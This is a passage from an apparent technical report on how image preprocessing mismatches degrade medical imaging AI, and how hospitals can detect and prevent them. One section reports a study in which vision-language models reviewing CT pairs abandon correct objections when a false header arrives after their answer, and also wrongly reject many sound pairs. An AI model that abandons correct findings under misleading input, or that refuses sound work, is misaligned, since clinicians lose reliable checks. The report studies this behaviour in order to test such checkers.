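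INT8 conversion sharply reduced the accuracy of some networks. EfficientNet-B0 lost between 9 and 84 points, depending on the converter. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) reports a similar result, with an accuracy of 0.16 until the researchers retrained the network for INT8. In *SysNoise*, however, EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.19 points. The conversion methods differed, so a hospital cannot predict the loss just from knowing that a model uses INT8.

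The medical results are more reassuring. Qu and colleagues converted seven networks that outline organs or brain regions in CT and MRI scans, and the largest fall in average Dice score was from 0.901 to 0.895, for nnU-Net. However, an average over as many as 133 structures could hide a larger loss in a small structure, and the study did not include tumours.

*Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports that a brain tumour classifier had an accuracy of 82.20% with FP32 and 82.37% with FP16 on 573 MRI images, a difference of one image. But Rane's experiment showed that accuracy can stay stable while some predictions become correct and others become wrong, and the 2026 paper does not report how many diagnoses changed.

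### When a small change alters a decision

A difference of one grey level usually has no effect on a diagnosis. It can change the diagnosis when the patient's score is close to the threshold and the differences across the image add up enough to move the score to the other side.

A simple model might multiply each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by the same weight w and add the results. If rounding randomly moves each pixel up or down by one level, most of the errors cancel, and the total typically changes by w × √50,176 = 224w. If a fault lowers every pixel by one level, the total changes by 50,176w, 224 times as much.

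A network's positive and negative weights can cancel much of a uniform shift in brightness, but they are less likely to cancel a difference that follows the anatomy. *SysNoise* found that changes in resizing and colour conversion often altered pixels at the edges and corners of objects, and a network may depend on those pixels to recognise a fracture or the border of a tumour.

Suppose a model reports a haemorrhage at scores of 0.50 or above, and a library update lowers every score by 0.01. A patient who scored 0.92 still gets a positive result, but one who scored 0.505 does not. If 2% of patients originally scored between 0.50 and 0.51, all their results change from positive to negative. Random changes of the same size would affect fewer patients and in both directions, so the model's sensitivity might stay the same.

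Rane's results fit this explanation. In one INT8 conversion that preserved accuracy, 84% of the changed decisions came from the 10% of photographs where the original network's top two class probabilities were closest. In a typical case, the network gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and conversion reversed their order. Conversions that badly damaged a network did not follow this pattern, because they also changed confident decisions.

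Images on which a network's decision is close therefore make good test images. Before converting any networks, Rane selected, for each one, the 200 training photographs on which its decision was closest. These photographs revealed all 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, while 200 random photographs missed two.

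## Detecting a mismatch and tracing its cause

A hospital can look for a mismatch by comparing its pipeline with the developers', or by monitoring the system's images and scores once it is in use. Comparing the pipelines is more reliable because both can process the same files, so any difference in the results must come from the software.

### The parity test

A parity test checks whether two pipelines produce the same array, or the same model output, from the same input file. An engineer can carry it out as follows:

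1. Collect test scans as original DICOM files.
2. Run each file through both pipelines and save the array after every stage.
3. Compare the two arrays at each stage and find the first stage where they differ.
4. Correct that stage and repeat the comparison until the final arrays agree.
5. Run the files through both complete systems, each with its own installed copy of the model, and compare the scores and decisions.

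The table shows invented results for one head CT:

| Stage | Largest difference between the arrays |
|---|---|
| Stored values | 0 |
| Hounsfield units | 0 |
| Stacked volume | 0 |
| Resampled volume | 60 HU |
| Window of 0 to 80 HU, scaled to 0–1 | 0.5 |

The arrays first differ after resampling. A difference of 60 HU beside the skull would fit the earlier example, in which linear interpolation gave 40 HU and a cubic spline gave −20 HU. The windowing code may be correct, since its input already differed. The engineer can test it separately by passing the same resampled volume through both versions.

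Before correcting a fault in a deployed system, the engineer should also run the same model on both final arrays. The number of decisions that change shows how much the fault matters and whether doctors need to review earlier patients.

A hospital can test for a mismatch by running the same scan files through the development and deployment systems and comparing the model's scores. It can use recent, unlabelled scans, because the scores should match whether or not they are right. Passing the test therefore does not show that the model is accurate on the hospital's patients.

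A parity test covers only the kinds of file it includes. Many of the faults described earlier leave an ordinary scan unchanged and appear only with a metal implant, a tilted scanner, a MONOCHROME1 header or a colour image. The test set needs examples of each kind of file the hospital may send to the model, from every scanner in use.

### Setting tolerances

Stored values are integers, so they should match exactly in both pipelines. Resampling and normalization use floating-point arithmetic, so two correct programs can give slightly different results. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so values near 1000 HU may differ by roughly 0.0001 HU. A tolerance of 0.01 HU allows for this and still reveals a different interpolation method. Running the development pipeline on two computers shows how much the results vary when nothing is wrong.

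A small average difference can hide a serious error. If 1% of voxels differ by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 and the rest are identical, the average difference is only 0.005. The engineer should therefore also look at the largest difference and at where in the image the differences occur.

The tolerance for differences in model scores depends on the decision threshold. If scores differ by no more than 0.002 and the threshold is 0.50, the decision can change only for patients who score between 0.498 and 0.502. The number of test files also limits how low a rate of changed decisions the test can establish. If no decision changes in 300 representative files, the true rate could still be about 1%, using the standard 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of files.

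*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* describes software that searches for slight alterations to each image that make two installations of the same model disagree. The software found such alterations for 21% to 43% of images with vision-only models and 32% to 98% with models that also process text. These figures do not predict how often the installations would disagree on unaltered scans.

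### Comparing stages with ML-EXray

In 2021, *ML-EXray* automated this kind of comparison for models on phones. Its software records the output of each preprocessing step and each network layer, then runs the same data through a reference pipeline. For each layer, it calculates the root-mean-square difference between the two runs, divided by the range of the layer's output. A sudden rise points to the operation that caused the error, and a large difference at the network's input points to preprocessing.

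Developers can also write short tests for particular faults. One test compares two colour images and, if they differ, swaps the red and blue channels in one of them. If the images then match, it reports a channel error. Similar tests could detect faults in medical images by mirroring a volume, inverting an X-ray or adding 1024 to a CT scan's pixel values. With *ML-EXray*, recording and testing a preprocessing step took 4 lines of code instead of 25.

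The fault-by-fault test of image classifiers mentioned earlier ranked the faults by how much accuracy fell:

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Wrong colour order | 7–19% |
| Wrong number range | Up to 20% |
| Rotation by 90° | 21–39% |

The ranking may not hold for medical images, many of which are greyscale. The losses also varied between tasks. In object detection, a wrong colour order or number range reduced performance by up to 4%, while a different resizing method reduced it by only 0.1%.

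The layer-by-layer comparison also revealed faults outside preprocessing. Two operations in TensorFlow's phone software had errors that reduced some 8-bit networks to 0% accuracy. Comparing only the input arrays would have missed these errors, so a parity test must also compare the outputs of the complete systems.

The method depends on a correct reference. *ML-EXray* notes that app developers often have no reference pipeline and have to write one themselves. If they misunderstand the range of input values the model expects, they may make the same mistake in both pipelines, and comparing the two won't reveal it. A hospital therefore needs the model developers' preprocessing code, or at least test files with the arrays that this code produced from them.

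Tests on saved files also miss changes that happen before the point where the test begins. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites a study in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different phone models, partly because of compression and the camera's own image processing. In a hospital, test files should follow the same route as patients' scans, including through any router that might recompress them.

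### The swap experiment

A parity test finds differences between pipelines, but it does not show how much of a model's poor performance they explain. New scanners and different patients may also contribute. A swap experiment separates these causes by running development images and hospital images through both pipelines, with the model kept fixed. The AUCs below are invented:

| | Development pipeline | Hospital pipeline |
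|---|---|---|
| Development images | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Hospital images | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Without the experiment, the hospital would know only that the AUC had fallen from 0.92 to 0.82. The images are the same within each row, so comparing the values in a row shows the effect of the pipeline. The hospital's pipeline lowers the AUC by 0.06 on development images and 0.07 on hospital images. Comparing the values in each column shows that the hospital's images lower the AUC by 0.03 with the development pipeline and 0.04 with the hospital's.

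If the hospital adopted the development pipeline, the model's AUC there should rise by 0.07, to 0.89. The remaining gap of 0.03 comes from differences in the scans, patients or diagnostic labels, and correcting the preprocessing would not remove it.

The interaction is the difference between the two pipeline effects, (0.89 − 0.82) − (0.92 − 0.86) = 0.01. The hospital's pipeline therefore lowers the AUC slightly more on the hospital's own images than on the developers' images. A large interaction would suggest a fault that affects only certain files. For example, if only the hospital's X-rays use MONOCHROME1 and its pipeline ignores the field that records this, the AUC might stay at 0.92 on development images but fall from 0.89 to 0.60 on hospital images. Testing the hospital's pipeline only on the developers' images would then not reveal the fault.

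Unlike a parity test, a swap experiment needs patients with known diagnoses, and it needs enough of them to measure small differences. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients in each set, an AUC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.03 gap between the image sets and the 0.01 interaction could therefore both be due to chance. The pipeline effect is usually more certain because it compares two results from the same patients. The hospital should also compare sensitivity and specificity at the model's fixed threshold, since a mismatch can shift every score without changing the AUC.

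A performance gap between image sets can be misleading even in a large study, because one set may be easier to classify. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes researchers who trained networks at two sites to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. A network trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.900 on NIH images and 0.924 on images from Rhode Island Hospital. Although its AUC was higher at the hospital, it still did worse there than a network trained on the hospital's own images, which reached 0.960. The researchers advised hospitals to test a model on local data behind the scenes before using it for patients.

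The full experiment also requires the development images in their original form, because the hospital's DICOM pipeline cannot process PNG copies. If only PNG copies remain, the hospital can still run its own images through both pipelines, which gives the 0.07 figure it most needs.

### Checking each incoming scan

Once the model is in use, software can check each scan before the model analyses it. The simplest checks apply rules to the DICOM header. They can reject a CT scan without rescale values, a series with unequal gaps between slices, or an image with more compression than the developers allowed. These rules find missing and impossible values, but they would have accepted the incorrect 0.75 mm spacing in CT-RATE.

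Comparing the header with the image can reveal some errors that look plausible. For example, air in a CT scan should measure about −1000 HU, and multiplying the number of slices by their spacing should give a believable body length.

A histogram check compares a scan's intensities with those of the training scans. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) resampled each scan, clipped and scaled its intensities, and counted the voxels in each intensity range. They then condensed these counts and measured the distance to the most similar training scan. The table shows the share of unusual scans that the check missed when it accepted 95% of normal ones. For comparison, the last column gives the share missed when the warning signal was disagreement among five segmentation networks.

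| Unusual scans | Missed by the histogram check | Missed by network disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI from other scanners | 0% | 66% |
| Brain MRI with reduced resolution along one axis | 9% | 77% |
| Head CT given to a chest CT model | 0% | 51% |
| Abdominal CT given to a chest CT model | 51% | 93% |
| Chest CT from other scanners | 88% | 90% |

A histogram takes little computation and revealed many changes that the networks' own uncertainty did not. But it ignores the position of each voxel, so flipping a scan or reversing its slices does not change it. The check's own preprocessing can also hide faults. If it scales every MRI scan to between 0 and 1, the check cannot detect that all the values were ten times too high. The software has to examine the final array that the model receives to find a preprocessing mismatch.

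Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, tested a more elaborate check on simulated header and preprocessing errors. One network compressed each head CT into 1,573 codes, and another estimated how likely that combination of codes was, given the training scans. The team altered 47 hospital scans in 15 ways. The AUC here measures how well the check separated altered scans from normal ones:

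| Alteration | AUC |
|---|---|
| All intensities reduced, apparently to 10% or 1% of their value | 1.00 |
| Skull removed | 1.00 |
| Background no longer 0 | 1.00 |
| Flipped front to back or upside down | 1.00 |
| Slices missing from the top | 0.96 |
| Flipped left to right | 0.55 |

The check was almost no better than chance at detecting left–right flips. Its perfect results were for large errors, so they do not show whether the check would detect a slightly different window or interpolation method.

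The haemorrhage network's own confidence was a poor substitute. On images with reduced intensities, it separated correct detections from false ones with an AUC of 0.36 or lower, so false detections often had higher confidence than correct ones.

Orientation therefore needs its own check. Kim and colleagues trained their network to predict the plane of an MRI slice when that information is missing, but software could also compare the prediction with the header. Adding the predicted plane to a tumour classifier reduced misdiagnoses from 30 to 23 on the test set, which suggests that the prediction is useful. However, predicting the plane cannot detect a left–right flip, because a mirrored axial slice is still axial.

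### False alarms

Published accuracy figures often come from easy tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports an input check with 99% detection accuracy and 2% false positives. The test used 50 brain MRI images and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. It included no corrupted MRI scans, so the results are weak evidence that the check can detect preprocessing faults.

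When faults are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 scan in 1,000 has a fault, and a check detects 95% of faulty scans but flags 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 scans, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. *MedPhysBench* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language models that check medical physics results. If 1% of the results were wrong, then for seven of the models, at most 9% of alarms would point to a real error.

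A preprocessing mismatch often affects every scan, or every scan from one machine. In the example above, the share of flagged scans would jump from 5% to 95% on the day the fault began. The alarm rate for each scanner is therefore more informative than any single alarm.

A false alarm rate measured at one hospital may not apply at another. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) set a detector of AI-generated chest X-rays to flag 5% of genuine NIH images. The detector flagged 568 of 957 genuine images (59.4%) from another collection, and a version with a different image encoder flagged 15.9%. A hospital has to set the threshold with its own images, but if those images already contain a mismatch, the mismatch will count as normal.

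### Vision-language models as input checkers

Some developers propose using vision-language models to check whether a scan agrees with its header. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested this with 60 pairs of chest CT reconstructions, each pair from the same examination. Software that measures nodule growth assumes that the series it compares cover the same anatomy. Avelar removed slices from one end, cut a gap in the middle, or shifted the range that each series covered. The slice positions were enough to determine the correct answer in every case.

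The models first judged each pair from an image of one vertical plane. For the defects they detected, Avelar then tested how they responded to a false header summary that described the pair as complete. In one condition the header came together with the image, and in the other it came after the model had answered. The table shows how often the model dropped its correct objection and accepted the pair:

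| Model | Header with the image | Header after the answer | Header after the answer, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 43% | 100% | 1% |

The warning was one sentence telling the model to trust the image if the two disagreed. These figures come from images that showed both series on a shared scale. When each series had its own position labels, the false header overturned 35% of Haiku's detections if it came with the image and 99% if it came afterwards.

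A neutral request to confirm the answer reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the models did not reverse their answers after just any follow-up question. The results depended on which source came last. When the Claude models saw the false header before the image, seeing the image corrected 98–100% of the errors that the header had caused.

This matters for AI agents that look at a scan and then request its header from the archive. Testing such a checker with images alone would miss the problem. Avelar recommends testing the checker with the contradictory header both beside the image and after the model's answer, and reporting missed defects separately from false refusals. Haiku, for example, missed few defects but refused 55% of sound pairs when it had only the shared-scale image.

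A simple program did better. It compared the extent and brightness of the two series in the same images and rejected a pair if they differed by more than 3%. It reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and missed 1 of 360 images with artificial defects and none of the 24 pairs with genuine differences in coverage, each shown in two ways. The study gives little reason to use a vision-language model for a fault that a program can measure directly. However, the study did not test GPT or Gemini models, and it used a one-line summary instead of a full DICOM header.

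### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring compares the header fields, images or model scores of a recent group of scans with those of an earlier reference group. *CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for chest X-rays, combined all three. According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), its developers simulated workflow failures by adding side views and children's X-rays. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a successor with a more detailed image encoder. Header fields are especially useful for tracing a cause, because a sudden change in the rescale intercept or compression method points to a particular step.

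Monitoring a model's output scores detects different changes from monitoring its input images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) simulated changes in the mix of mammography scanners. With 250 examinations, score monitoring detected 25% of these changes, while monitoring image features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Score monitoring was better at detecting changes in disease prevalence. The false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% for most datasets, but somewhat higher for score monitoring on mammograms. Their method can separate a change in prevalence from a change in the images, but it does not show whether new patients or new equipment changed the images.

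*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested alterations closer to preprocessing faults. The study applied 30 changes to chest X-rays, including changes in brightness, contrast and resolution, and monitored two fixed classifiers. With groups of 200 images, monitoring the classifiers' internal features detected 97% of the changes, while monitoring their raw scores detected 52%. Both methods gave false alarms in 3–7% of tests on unaltered images.

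An alarm does not prove that the model has become less accurate. Badea and colleagues also altered the internal features without changing any output, and feature monitoring raised an alarm all six times. Such an alarm is a good reason to run a parity test, but it does not show that past diagnoses were wrong.

Detecting smaller changes takes more images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. A combined image and score monitor detected the change after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed stable. In a separate simulation, the monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients with groups of 4,000 images but not with groups of 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A fault that alters every image should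 be easier to find than a change in the mix of patients, but a fault that affects only one rarely used scanner may not be.

Score monitoring can miss a mismatch completely if the fault changes which patients get high scores but not the scores as a group:

| Patient | Score before the fault | Score after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Diseased, B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Healthy, C | 0.3 | 0.7 |
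| Healthy, D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both columns contain the same four scores in a different order, with an average of 0.5. No test that uses only the distribution of scores could find a difference, yet the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the model now misses patient B and wrongly flags patient C.

A mismatch that exists from the first day of deployment causes no drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes monitoring that works without diagnoses by comparing recent scores with an earlier reference and raising an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. If the hospital collected its reference after installing the faulty pipeline, both sets of scores contain the same fault and the difference stays near zero. Using the developers' images as the reference would avoid this, but ordinary differences between the sites could then cause constant alarms.

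The files from the parity test are a steadier reference. The hospital can store them with the arrays and scores from the development pipeline, then rerun them after every software update. The patients and scanners in these files never change, so any new difference must come from the hospital's system.

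## Keeping preprocessing the same from development to hospital

A parity test shows that two pipelines agree, but the result holds only until one of them changes. Developers can prevent many differences by shipping their preprocessing with the model, and can reduce the harm from the rest by training the model to tolerate them. Hospitals still have to retest after every change, and they need an exact description of the preprocessing to test against.

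### Shipping the preprocessing with the model

If the hospital runs the developers' own code or settings, nobody has to write a second version of the pipeline. Developers can package preprocessing in several ways:

| Package | What it carries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net plans file | Voxel spacing, normalization scheme and training-set statistics | The conversion from DICOM to NIfTI, and the code that carries out the plan |
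| MONAI bundle | The network, a list of preprocessing steps and the expected library versions | Whether the hospital installs those versions |
| Container | The developers' code and all its libraries | Everything that happens to the scan before the container receives it |
| Operations inside the exported network | Windowing, resizing or normalization as the network's first layers | File reading, slice order and orientation |

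A plans file is small and takes no extra work to produce, because nnU-Net writes it during training. It contains settings but no code, so a hospital that runs the model in other software still depends on someone's reimplementation of the preprocessing.

MONAI is an open-source, PyTorch-based framework for medical imaging. A bundle's configuration file lists the preprocessing steps in order, such as reorienting to RAS, resampling to 1.5 mm and scaling the intensities, and MONAI runs them from this file. If the file leaves out a setting, such as the interpolation method, MONAI uses the installed version's default.

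A container is a sealed copy of a program together with the software it needs. It protects the pipeline from changed library defaults only if the build script fixes every version or the developers deliver the finished container. The libraries in a finished container receive no security updates, so somebody eventually has to rebuild it and test it again.

Building a preprocessing step into the network keeps that step with the trained weights. For a window of 0 to 80 HU, the first layer can clip its input to that range and divide by 80, so the hospital only has to supply HU values. If the hospital's old code still applies the window first, the scan is windowed twice and turns almost black.

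None of these packages can undo a conversion made by the archive. If a router applies lossy compression to a scan before the container receives it, the container processes a damaged image. An engineer can check the route by sending a test scan from the scanner to the container, decoding the pixels at both ends, and comparing the stored values. Comparing the files byte by byte would raise false alarms, because lossless compression changes the file but not the pixel values.

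### Training for tolerance

Developers can also vary the preprocessing during training. Each time the network receives a training image, software prepares the image with randomly chosen settings, such as the interpolation method, compression level or intensity scale. The label stays the same, so the network learns to give the same answer for every version.

In the studies described earlier, the gains from changing the training images depended on the fault. Training with mixed resize methods recovered most of the accuracy lost to nearest-neighbour resizing in *SysNoise*, while Jo and colleagues' training on compressed mammograms recovered about a third of the loss at the highest compression. Both methods reduced performance on ordinary images only slightly or not at all.

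When preprocessing differs greatly between development and deployment, training a model to tolerate the difference is a poor substitute for correcting it. In Yan and colleagues' hippocampus study, resampling the scans to the right spacing worked much better than training with varied spacings.

Training a network to tolerate shifts in HU values can also make those values less informative. Suppose training adds a random shift of up to 15 HU in either direction to each head CT. A uniform area at 50 HU could then be normal brain at 35 HU or fresh blood at 65 HU, so the network has to compare it with the surrounding tissue. This works for a small haemorrhage with normal brain beside it, but less well for swelling that darkens the whole brain, because no normal brain remains. This training also would not help with a missing intercept of −1024, because the resulting error of 1024 HU is far outside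 the range of shifts.

A hospital usually cannot make a product it has bought more tolerant of preprocessing differences, because that requires retraining the network. Developers who train a network for this tolerance should still publish their intended preprocessing settings and test the network at both those settings and altered ones.

### Retesting after every change

Some changes need only a software comparison, while others need scans from patients with known diagnoses:

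| Change | Compare arrays and scores on stored files | Test accuracy on patients with known diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Image-reading or resizing library | Yes | Only if the results differ |
| Archive or router | Yes, with files sent along the same route as patients' scans | Only if the results differ |
| New model version | Yes, for the arrays; the scores should change | Yes |
| New scanner or scanning protocol | This cannot settle the question, because the scans themselves are new | Yes |

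Comparing the arrays and scores from before and after a library update may take only a few minutes of computing time, and if they match, the earlier accuracy results still apply. Testing accuracy again takes far more work. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 patients with the disease. If the disease is haemorrhage and 10% of scans show it, someone has to establish the diagnosis for about 1,400 scans.

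Finding out that a change has happened may be the hardest part. The staff who maintain the archive may not know that a model depends on its compression settings. A hospital can add its AI systems to the list of services that staff must test before they change an archive or router. It can also run the stored files every night, which would catch unannounced changes. Keeping the previous version installed lets the hospital return to it while an engineer looks for the cause.

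### What another team needs to reproduce an array

In *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) rebuilt three leading algorithms from a pathology competition using only the published papers. Details that seemed minor proved critical to performance, and their importance was hard to appreciate before the rebuilding began. The papers generally described the models well, but were less clear about the preprocessing.

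*Toward improving reproducibility in neuroimaging deep learning studies* recommends describing every adjustable parameter and manual step. One of its examples is the threshold at which ANTs, a program that aligns brain scans, stops refining an alignment, because changing this threshold can heavily affect the result. The paper also suggests publishing the preprocessed data with the raw data.

Published arrays are useful because written instructions and code can disagree. Innolitics' *Medical Imaging AI/ML Engineering Guide* (2025), a consultancy's guide for engineers, gives sensible advice, but some of its sample code does not follow it:

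| Advice in the guide | What the sample code does |
|---|---|
| Use the position and orientation fields to order slices | Sorts by the z coordinate alone, which fails on sagittal scans |
| Leave padding values out of the rescale | Rescales every pixel |
| Check the reconstruction kernel, the scanner setting that trades sharpness against noise | Looks for a field called "ReconstructionKernel", although DICOM calls it "ConvolutionKernel", and so finds no kernel in any file |

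The sample code also uses a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 if the header lacks these fields. A CT scan that has lost its intercept would therefore pass through without a warning. A specification should include a rule for missing fields, because that rule determines whether the program stops or fails silently.

The next table is a short specification for an imaginary model that detects haemorrhage on head CT. It covers the problems in Innolitics' guide as well as the resampling and windowing steps.

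| Step | Rule | Reject the scan if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | Use one original axial series with a kernel on the attached list | No series qualifies, or several do |
| 2. Check compression | Read the Lossy Image Compression field | The field is "01" |
| 3. Decode | Read integers using Bits Stored, High Bit and Pixel Representation; mark pixels that hold the padding value | Any of the three fields is missing |
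| 4. Convert to HU | Calculate slope × stored value + intercept as 32-bit floating-point numbers; set marked pixels to −1000 | The slope or intercept is missing |
| 5. Stack | Sort by position along the line perpendicular to the slices | Gaps differ by more than 0.1 mm, or the stack is skewed |
| 6. Orient | Order the axes z, y, x, increasing towards the head, back and left | The orientation field is missing |
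| 7. Resample | Multiply each axis's size by its spacing in mm and round to get the new size; use trilinear interpolation with the outer edges of the grids aligned and no blurring beforehand; repeat edge values outside the old sample points | Slices are more than 5 mm apart |
| 8. Crop or pad | Make the array 192 × 224 × 224; centre it in y and x; in z, keep the top slice and cut or pad at the bottom; pad with −1000 HU | – |
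| 9. Window | Clip to 0–80 HU and divide by 80 | Any value is infinite or undefined |

The developers should also list the exact version of every library, identify the model file by a checksum, and supply test scans along with the array produced by each preprocessing step.

A worked example helps an engineer find mistakes early. In this one, the original scan has 32 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, and each voxel measures 0.45 × 0.45 × 5 mm. Step 7 produces 160 slices of 230 × 230 pixels. Step 8 then removes 3 pixels from each side of every slice and adds 32 slices of air below the head. If the intercept is −1024, step 4 converts a stored value of 1089 in a uniform area of blood to 65 HU, and step 9 converts the 65 HU to 0.8125.

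Even this example involves a choice that researchers could easily leave out of a paper. The slices are 512 × 0.45 = 230.4 mm wide, so fitting 230 pixels between the same outer edges gives a spacing of 1.002 mm. A program that uses a spacing of exactly 1 mm samples the image at slightly different points. If a paper omits ten such details, and each has two reasonable interpretations, its description fits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different pipelines.

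### Reporting checklists and published papers

The main reporting checklist for this field is CLAIM, which first appeared in 2020. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents the current version, which 72 panel members helped revise in two survey rounds. Under Item 9, researchers should describe their preprocessing in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including normalization, resampling, changes in bit depth, window settings, software versions and all configuration settings. Separate items cover cropping and the scanning protocol.

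Item 9 of the checklist does not mention slice order, left–right orientation, lossy compression or the order of the steps. Its general request for reproducible detail covers them, but an author who follows only the named examples could leave them out. The checklist applies only to research papers, so a manufacturer can sell a product without publishing any of these details.

*Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues, 2021) examined 186 papers, published between 2016 and 2020, on networks that diagnose cancer. Of these, 128 (69%) described their preprocessing, but only 98 (53%) described it reproducibly. Among the 179 that developed a model, 74 (41%) gave the version of the modelling software and 35 (20%) provided source code. Most of the papers came out before CLAIM or soon after it, so their authors had little chance to follow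 it.

Later figures vary widely:

| Review | Scope | Result for preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* | Bladder cancer | 42.9% met the item |
| *Leading Towards a Translation Readiness Framework* | Retinal photographs | 95% |
| *Leading Towards a Translation Readiness Framework* | Optical coherence tomography, which images the eye in cross-section | 82.6% |

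The eye review may have used a less strict standard. It refers to preprocessing techniques that studies "applied", and a study can apply a technique without describing it well enough for others to repeat it.

The largest of these analyses, *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), combined assessments of 421 papers from 15 reviews. It was also lenient, counting partly reported items as reported. The median paper met 68% of the items that applied to it. Preprocessing was not among the 11 items missing from at least half of the papers, but its reporting tended to decline among papers published after the checklist appeared. The correlation was weak to moderate, and because the reviews covered different subjects, the decline may partly reflect which papers they chose.

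Few authors publish the code, data or protocol that would settle a disagreement about what their text means. Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, found source code for 23 of 325 papers and available data for 5. Only 12.3% of the papers said where to find the full study protocol. *Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks* compared three earlier studies and found that two lacked elements needed to reproduce their results, such as preprocessing details or complete, working code.

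A paper that claims to have followed the CLAIM checklist may still lack a full description. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarizes a review of 118 papers. Only 12 included a completed checklist, while 70 mentioned following it without proof. The reviewers checked the claims item by item and found that an average of 81% were valid. A hospital that wants to rebuild a pipeline should therefore ask the developers for code and test arrays even if the paper cites CLAIM.

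### Duties on manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that diagnose disease from scans. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell such a product. FDA published it in January 2025 as a draft "not for implementation" and still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding.

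The draft includes an example model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. Hospitals could use a model card to check which scans the product accepts, but it has little room for the detail in the nine-step specification above, so manufacturers would need to supply that detail separately.

The final version has been slow to arrive. An earlier FDA agenda put it on the B-list, for lower-priority guidance. In January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the FDA commissioner previewed plans to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, but did not name them. On 2 October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) also published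 a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, asking about testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

The rules for software changes are further along. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* is final, and the current version dates from August 2025. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. FDA's guidance also describes changes that still need a new application.

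A plan could cover a new image-reading library, for example. The manufacturer might promise to process 300 stored scans with the old and new versions, and to release the update only if every array agrees within 0.01 HU. The parity test would then be part of the product's authorization. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes. If a hospital replaces its archive with one that compresses scans, the plan does not require anyone to test the product, because the product itself has not changed.

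The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, splits the responsibility more explicitly. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include specifications for the input data where appropriate. It also requires the organisation using the system to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. Once these high-risk rules apply, a manufacturer could have to state that its model needs uncompressed CT scans, and a hospital that compresses them could share responsibility for the result. The Act does not specify how exact the specifications must be, so "non-contrast head CT" and the nine-step table could both count.

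Separate EU rules for medical devices require manufacturers to state minimum requirements for hardware and computer networks. If a device works with other equipment, which could include an archive or router, the combination must also be safe. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices need approval from an independent assessor (a notified body) for changes that could affect safety or performance. A new interpolation method could be such a change even if the model's weights stay the same.

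### Recalls and adverse-event reports

In the United States, manufacturers must report a malfunction to FDA if a repeat would likely cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database and publishes recalls separately. These records can document individual faults but probably understate how often preprocessing harms a model's performance.

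A silent failure is reported only if somebody notices it and connects it with the software. If the model misses a haemorrhage that the radiologist sees, the patient comes to no harm and the miss looks like an ordinary model error. If both miss it, an investigation may focus on the radiologist.

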